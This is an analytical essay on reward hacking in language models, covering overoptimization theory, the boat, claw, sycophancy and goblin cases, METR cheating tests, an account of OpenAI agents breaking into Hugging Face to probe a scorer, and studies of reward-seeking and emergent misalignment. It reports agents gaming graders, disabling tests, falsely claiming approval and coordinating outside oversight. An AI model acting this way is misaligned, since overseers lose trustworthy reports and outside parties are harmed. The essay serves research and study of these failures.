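These experiments are four years old, and their gold standard was itself a model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit. The RL formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to human-written ones, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

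*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak's position must also depend on how many human comparisons the proxy was trained on. It examines how far a developer with a given number of comparisons should let the model drift.

### When the true value has a single peak

The three-answer example has the same shape under best-of-$n$ sampling. The procedure returns C if any of the $n$ samples is C, and returns B only if all of them are. The expected true value is therefore

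$$0.99^n - 0.8 \times 0.49^n.$$

It rises from 0.60 for one sample to 0.93 for six, then falls to 0.37 for 100 and below 0.01 for 500. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more answers the proxy scores, the more likely it is to have overrated the highest-scoring one.

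Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem on the "inevitability of reward hacking" for best-of-$n$ and similar methods. Under this theorem, the true value changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), or fall and then rise. Hacking is inevitable only if the true value rises with the proxy among the lowest-scoring answers and falls with it among the highest-scoring ones. More optimization keeps helping if the highest-scoring answers really are the best.

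As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy scores lie between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The average value of the answer chosen by best-of-$n$ is then 0.205 with one sample, 0.048 with ten and 0.25 with 138, after which it falls toward zero. The curve changes direction twice, so a developer who stopped at ten samples would miss the higher peak. A single peak is safe to assume when the true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, as it does from B to A to C.

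Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy models on the judgements of a larger reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and choosing the right $n$ avoided the loss. In others, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the best policy was the original model. They also built a case by hand in which the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. In that case, from around 50 samples, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-$n$.

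### The argument that strong optimization ends in catastrophe

None of these results limits how bad the outcome can be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the outcome will tend to be catastrophic when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective. They consider objectives that score outcomes, such as the complete history of a power grid, but not the actions that led to them. The agent in their model knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

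They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the performance levels of two robots. The first has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward function. It is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible.

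One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is a coding agent that runs a utility's grid software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew of them, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

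Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary reward. The KL term compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one with probability $\varepsilon$. The number $p$ is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. It matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

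Whether this minimum is too high to meet in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real system. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel. Any large company could meet that minimum, but doing so would not make a proxy safe.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome. A full record of an outcome may well be that long, but the formula counts only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome from the rest. That would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion.

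The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Reward models are built to generalize from one such case to another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that a group will be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. This follows if the outcomes in a group are all reachable or all unreachable together. But it is doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid ran all year without a blackout", which contains so many outcomes that a capable agent could almost always reach one of them. The multiplier $1/p$ would then be close to 1.

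They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimization limit does better than an uninformed policy, provided that such policies are not all equally good. This matches the middle rows of the table above, where a flawed proxy raised the true value from 0.60 to more than 0.90. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it.

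### The reply that training stops early

Defenders of reward training answer that no developer maximizes a proxy to the end, because developers restrain the model with KL penalties and clipping and stop training after a limited number of steps. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built misspecified rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds that a KL penalty can produce a good policy from a flawed reward if the reference policy is already good enough.

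The theorems are compatible with this reply. A hackable proxy is one that training could exploit, and whether it does depends on the path that training takes. Policy-gradient training reinforces only answers that the model produces, so it may never find a trick that the starting model would try once in a billion attempts. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues also may not cover language models. A model has billions of parameters, but the number of possible texts is so much larger that the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all policies, with no volume. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets without volume and fails for others. This possible exception offers little reassurance, though, because a single pair of policies like "always A" and "always C" is enough to make a proxy hackable.

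The 2026 theorem is also far from current practice. Companies mostly train a model for a limited time and then release it with fixed parameters, so it is not explicitly maximizing any objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that today's development pipelines produce, but they leave open when models released this way are safe.

Knowing when to stop optimising is a harder problem for defenders. In the three-answer example, the proxy score rises steadily from 0.56 to 0.95, even after the true value starts to fall, so the score alone does not show when to stop. The KL penalty does not show this either, because the developer has to choose its weight. The tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues finds the point where the true value peaks, but it needs a sample of true rewards.

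Such a sample can be much smaller than the data needed for training. If people checked 200 answers from the model at $b = 0.1$, they would expect to find about 16 fabrications, compared with two from the starting model. The developer could then stop there or correct the reward. This works only if the checkers can recognize fabrications. If C is polished enough to convince them too, their ratings will rise along with the proxy while the true value falls.

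## The examples critics use, and what each one shows

Popular accounts of reward hacking rely on a small set of stories. An August 2026 explainer in MIT Technology Review opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and traces the behavior to a boat in a video game. Other accounts add a robot claw, a flattering chatbot, a chatbot fixated on goblins, and tests by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The score was used to train the model in some of these cases and only to test it in others, so not every case can show that rewards taught a model to cheat.

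| Case | What earned a high score | What the designers wanted | What the model did | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, 2016 | Hitting targets along a racecourse | Finishing the race | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets | Training |
| Claw, 2017 | Looking right to a person watching a video | Grasping an object | Hovered between the object and the camera | Training |
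| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Approval from users, among other signals | Useful, honest answers | Flattered users | Training |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | A playful, "nerdy" style | That style without verbal tics | Kept mentioning goblins and gremlins | Training |
| METR's tests, 2025 | A high mark on a test task | A solution by the intended methods | Cheated in 70% to 95% of attempts | Testing |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Proof of having exploited a given software flaw | An exploit of that flaw, without outside help | Attacked another company's systems | Testing, after training that had rewarded similar cheating |

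### The boat and the claw

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark first described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an RL agent to play CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. They assumed the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

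Later versions of the story change some details. According to MIT Technology Review, the solution was to give fewer points for the targets and more for finishing. Amodei and Clark reported no such fix. They proposed having the agent imitate human players, asking people to judge its play, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent toward the final goal. But OpenAI didn't design the points. It used the game's own score. Developers do something similar when they train a coding model on tests that programmers wrote for another purpose.

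Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind blame such cases on a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". They are right about the boat. The agent learned to do what it was rewarded for, and a reward for finishing a race is easy to write. The case is evidence that one reward was bad, but it doesn't support the broader claim that reward is the wrong kind of objective.

Other tasks are harder to specify. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that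 a weaker one would miss. A reward that works for one model may therefore fail for a stronger one.

The claw comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind that tried one of the remedies Amodei and Clark had proposed. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. The agent then trained on a reward that a program inferred from these choices, as in RLHF. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant result.

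On a grasping task, however, the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The method requires less planning than people often imply when they describe the robot as fooling a person. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that in such early cases simple programs found high-scoring behavior more or less by accident. Some attempts would have put the claw in front of the object by chance, and training reinforced what the evaluator liked. Human feedback had removed the need to write a rule, but the reward now depended on what a person could see from one camera. The problem was easy to fix because anyone with a better view could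 tell that the claw was empty. It's harder to provide such a view of a long legal analysis or a large computer program.

### The flattering chatbot

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model flattered people. OpenAI withdrew the update and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

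OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. The popular explanation, that users gave a thumbs-up to flattery and the model learned to provide it, covers only the ratings. OpenAI's first statement supports that explanation, because in it the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

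OpenAI also said, as Futurism reports, that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Changing how much each reward counts can reverse what training encourages, even if each reward still measures the same thing. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 1 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the reward from user ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.72. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70.

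The episode is therefore evidence that a company can combine useful rewards badly and fail to notice, but it gives little support to the view that rewards are unsound in general. Before releasing an update, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at measures that include their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This trial is likely to share the weakness of a reward built from the same ratings. Expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behavior, according to Futurism, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

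### The goblins

The goblins are a less harmful case with a clearer cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A setting called Nerdy, in which the model was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

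OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers with the creature words than to answers to the same task without them, which nobody had intended.

Even a slight preference in the reward can matter. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the four that mention a goblin get a reward of 0.72 and the others get 0.70. Because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, the goblin answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if four answers were correct and four were wrong. OpenAI doesn't name the method it used, but any method that compares answers can amplify a small, consistent preference.

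During training, mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers written with them. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught later models the same habit. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

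Of the popular cases, this one gives the best evidence that a reward caused a particular behavior, because OpenAI could compare the reward's scores for similar answers and watch the habit grow during training. Imitation helped preserve the habit, so reward training was not the only stage involved. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, which is the kind of repair defenders of reward training expect to be possible.

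### Asking a model not to cheat

METR published a test in June 2025 that critics often cite because it seems to rule out an innocent misunderstanding. It gave a model the same task with different instructions and counted how often the model cheated. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the methods the designer had in mind | 95% |
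| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A plea to take no shortcuts, because the work would help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The small differences between these rates are not good evidence that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse, or that mentioning Alzheimer's research helps. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts for each instruction. With 20 attempts, the gap between 80% and 70% is only two attempts. The more reliable finding is that cheating stayed common under every instruction.

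METR did not use the score to train the model, so this is evaluation cheating. The test shows that the model already tended to cheat and that a polite request did not remove the tendency, but it cannot show where the tendency came from. Rogero also cites newer cases in which models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had been told not to cheat, then ignored the instruction, so missing the instruction doesn't explain all of the cheating.

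Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks in February and March 2026. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a given software flaw. A successful exploit reveals a secret string called a flag, which the model submits as proof. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, programs that can act on a computer. It had turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its products and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

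The isolation failed on July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control over part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

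#### What the agents were looking for

MIT Technology Review wrote that the models were "just looking for answers to a test question". This account comes from OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, which described models trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's technical report a month later still described agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

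Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by an unintended route. They searched Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer made its decision.

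Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because an agent that can already produce the required answer gains little from an answer key. The two accounts may partly describe different moments. OpenAI reports that on July 8, before the attack, agents asked one another for public material about the tests. The attack came after two days in which much of the discussion had turned to deceiving the scorer.

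A student who steals the answers still wants to hand in correct ones, but these agents were looking for a way to make any submission pass. This is closer to the critics' fear that training on scores produces models that pursue the score itself.

Other findings fit that explanation less well. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to do this. Some of these agents had little to lose, since they had nearly used up their budgets or assumed the scorer would reject them anyway. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents, even when the agents' written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the task.

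OpenAI has a plausible explanation for this cooperation. It trains its models to work together through an official communication tool, and it believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. If so, reward training contributed to the attack partly by teaching the agents a useful skill, which they then misused.

#### Whether training had rewarded the behavior

The July runs were tests, so the attack itself was cheating on an evaluation. But OpenAI reviewed the earlier training of the models involved and found that this training had rewarded similar behavior.

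In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

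Unsolvable tasks helped lead agents to leave notes for one another. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave agents in training several tasks that depended on files they could not reach. One agent left a note asking whether anyone had the missing file, and others began leaving notes too. The research model was in training while this early message board was in use.

Rogero writes that OpenAI trained its models while they were hacking its internal systems, and that this reinforced the hacking. OpenAI's report supports this for the events in May. But according to the report, a more serious takeover of an internal system happened during an ExploitGym evaluation between June 26 and July 4. A score from that evaluation would not have reinforced anything.

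No outsider has fully checked the connection between training and the attack. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their account, although they say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. OpenAI's admission that it rewarded cheating is credible because it is embarrassing. But a rise in cheating during training does not by itself prove that the rewards caused all of it. The models were also becoming more capable, so they may have found loopholes they would have used earlier if they had known how. A better test would be to train the same model again with those loopholes closed.

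The design of the July test also made cheating more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that it uses in its products. In these preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Instructions made little difference in METR's test, but OpenAI changed much more than one sentence, which may explain the apparent conflict. OpenAI's result suggests that the setting can greatly affect whether a reward-trained model cheats, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

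### Whether reward training is the cause

These cases do not establish that reward training causes cheating, because none of the popular ones compares a reward-trained model with an otherwise identical model trained differently. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, which shows that the problem is common enough to find. Their list can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because people rarely collect stories about training runs in which nothing went wrong.

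Models can also learn shortcuts without reward training. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied a model trained on labeled chest X-rays to recognize pneumonia. According to Rogero, the model used signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

Such a shortcut can look successful. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 scans, 70% of them with pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000, 10% with pneumonia. A model that labels every scan from the first hospital as pneumonia and every scan from the second as healthy is right 80% of the time. But its rule is useless at a third hospital because it has learned nothing about lungs.

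Rogero counts this as reward hacking, since a label stood in for the real goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the recent incidents have roots in machine learning's older problem with shortcuts. They are right about the common cause, but RL adds a way to discover and strengthen new kinds of shortcuts. The X-ray model could only use patterns in a fixed set of images. It could not change the labels or break into the hospital's computers to find the diagnoses. An RL agent tries out its own actions, and if one of them succeeds by interfering with the scorer, training makes that action more likely.

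Experiments give some support to this explanation. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained with RL in settings with loopholes. Models learned to exploit the loopholes in nearly all of these settings. In some, a model found a loophole by chance, was rewarded, and came to rely on it. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, found that as training progressed, the model o3 increasingly favored the preferences of the program grading it when they conflicted with human instructions.

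Thaman built a benchmark for reward hacking in 2026 and, according to Rogero, found that RL after pre-training is associated with higher rates of reward hacking. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because models with more RL may also be newer, more capable or better at using tools.

Other researchers found that RL does not reliably produce cheating even when they want it to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through RL. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't easily carry cheating from one problem to another. Models can evidently learn to cheat by imitation, though some learn more easily than others. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried cheating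 between problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

The GRPO arithmetic helps reconcile these results. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of trying an exploit on a problem it can't solve honestly. The exploit then appears in less than 1% of groups of eight attempts, so it may be rare in many training runs. When it does appear, it is the only success in its group and gets an advantage of +2.65. On a problem the model always solves honestly, the exploit gets the same reward as the other seven answers, so it isn't reinforced. Cheating should therefore grow fastest when a model is capable enough to find an exploit but often faces tasks it can't solve in the intended way. That fits OpenAI's account of its impossible training tasks, though OpenAI hasn't tested this explanation directly.

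### How common and how serious the cheating is

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. If they always did, the problem would get worse with every release. In Rogero's summary, ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of how readily models exploit tests, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Cursor found the same general pattern, but with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found less cheating among more capable models.

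These results can all be correct, because ability has two opposite effects. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so it has fewer occasions to cheat, but it is also better at finding exploits. Suppose models use every exploit they find. A weak model that fails at 60% of tasks and finds an exploit in a fifth of those cheats on 12% of tasks. A stronger model that fails at 20% and finds an exploit in half of those cheats on 10%. If the stronger model fails at 80% of tasks on a harder benchmark and still finds exploits in half of those, it cheats on 40%. This fits Thaman's finding that models which behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, and it means that a low cheating rate on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model is honest.

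Tests also tend to use tasks that invite cheating, so the cheating rates they find are a poor guide to ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked at 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success occurred in about 2% of sessions (roughly 170), as did severe cases of avoiding oversight. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not turn off a test, then quietly turned it off.

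The sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so 2% may not be the rate for all users. The study also counted false and overconfident statements even when nothing like a score was at stake. It shows that serious misbehavior occurs outside artificial tests, but not how much of it comes from reward training. Still, at a 2% rate, a company that runs thousands of sessions a day would have dozens of severe cases daily.

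Ariana Azarbal, a research fellow at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that for now reward hacking looks like "a nuisance rather than an existential threat", though she added that it isn't harmless. Grace Huckins, who wrote the article, saw no sign that the attack on Hugging Face had caused real harm beyond damage to OpenAI's reputation. But she warned that researchers who rely on AI for safety research could receive a convincing paper from a model that had not done the research it described. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, is more worried, even about current methods. He compares fixing the problem to whack-a-mole, with smarter models getting better at hiding what they do.

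One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". "Nuisance" is too mild a word for an attack that gave agents control over part of another company's systems, though it fits a chatbot that talks about goblins and perhaps many of the false claims in coding sessions, which a careful user can catch. OpenAI had investigated the agents' unauthorized activity in late June and decided not to stop the test. It discovered the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it.

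## Whether learning to cheat changes a model's other behaviour

OpenAI admitted that its training had rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is still unclear what the models learned from those rewards. A model that cheats on programming tests may have learned a few tricks that work only on those tests, or it may have learned something broader, such as putting the grader's verdict ahead of the user's instructions. The critics' warning that flawed rewards are dangerous, not merely wasteful, depends largely on models learning the broader lesson.

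### Being shaped by reward and seeking it

Training a model with RL does not necessarily make it "want" reward, though people often say it does. Reward strengthens some of the model's tendencies, and a desire for reward need not be among them. Suppose one model stores the expected test results in its code because that used to pass the tests, while another works out what the grader will check and supplies it. Reward has shaped both models, but only the second seeks it. The difference may not show until the grader starts checking something else.

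Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that RL will not usually produce agents whose main aim is reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting reward.

One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations about trash, bins and arm movements that led to the action. Later the robot discovers that the button causes the reinforcement. It still has no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened any plan to obtain reinforcement. If it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing, it has a reason not to start, because it would end up putting less trash in the bin.

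Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Training also favors agents that pursue anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for an agent that goes to red objects.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some RL methods end with the reward-maximizing policy, but they assume the agent explores everything. Turner points out that, under this assumption, a person's own learning would force them to travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But people can decline to try the drug, and a real agent never tries most of the actions available to it.

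The argument correctly rejects the claim that RL produces reward-seekers by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast about language models. Turner later limited it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of their environment. A program that instead searches for the action with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward.

More importantly, the robot learns about trash before it learns about reward, whereas a language model learns about graders, unit tests and reward functions in pretraining, before RL begins. Reasoning about the grader can therefore appear in its early rollouts, and training will strengthen that reasoning if it increases reward. Turner wrote that he had not yet analyzed the case of a pretrained language model, and that a broad mix of tasks might favor thoughts about reward. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, all of them can reinforce a habit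 of working out what the grader rewards, but only one can reinforce a trick specific to that task.

Early evidence supported Turner's view. Anthropic studied reward tampering, in which a model alters the mechanism that computes its own reward, and found that its model almost never did this when it had the opportunity. But a model can seek a grader's approval without tampering, and that is harder to detect.

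### A test of whose preferences a model follows

A model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI and Apollo Research study of o3 mentioned earlier, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

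Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that presented the preference as fact. The documents did not describe how AI models respond to it, so a model could not simply copy the behavior.

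The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and another copy read the reverse. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model follows the grader's preference rather than the users'.

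The method depends on a conflict between the two parties. It failed in preliminary experiments, where the researchers described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

The researchers also checked the method by training three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please.

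They then applied it to checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from an o3 run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader rose during the run. Preferences among users, the leadership and European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

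The most striking numbers came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
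|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The documents describing a grader that rewards honesty did change its behavior, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task completed. This suggests that the checkpoint was already acting as if graders reward completion, and that it would be honest mainly where it expected honesty to score well.

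Training that directly rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had independently trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, this model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller effect, according to the researchers' summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Redwood had also judged that this second model had learned the cheating less deeply.

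The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents might favor one party. Their test is easier to meet than Turner's definition, since a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task has still finished the task. In one transcript that comes closer to his definition, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. But the researchers picked that transcript for its clarity.

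Turner was therefore right that reward-seeking isn't automatic, and his remark about broad training now looks more relevant than his main forecast. It is less certain whether models value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) considers the first more likely for current models. It also warns that safety training might teach such a model only that graders want good behavior, which would help little when the model sees no grader.

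### From narrow cheating to general misconduct

A model's behavior can also get worse without the model taking graders into account. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes many other kinds of behavior worse.

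One explanation is that the pre-training text contains many kinds of speakers, and those who secretly plant security flaws are likely to be malicious in other ways. Training a model to write their code may therefore make their other opinions and habits more likely to appear in its responses.

Writing insecure code is sabotage, whereas reward hacking can be as minor as storing five test results. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) partly addressed this difference by training models on examples of cheating on harmless tasks. This supervised training still doesn't reproduce RL, in which a model discovers a trick itself and is rewarded for it.

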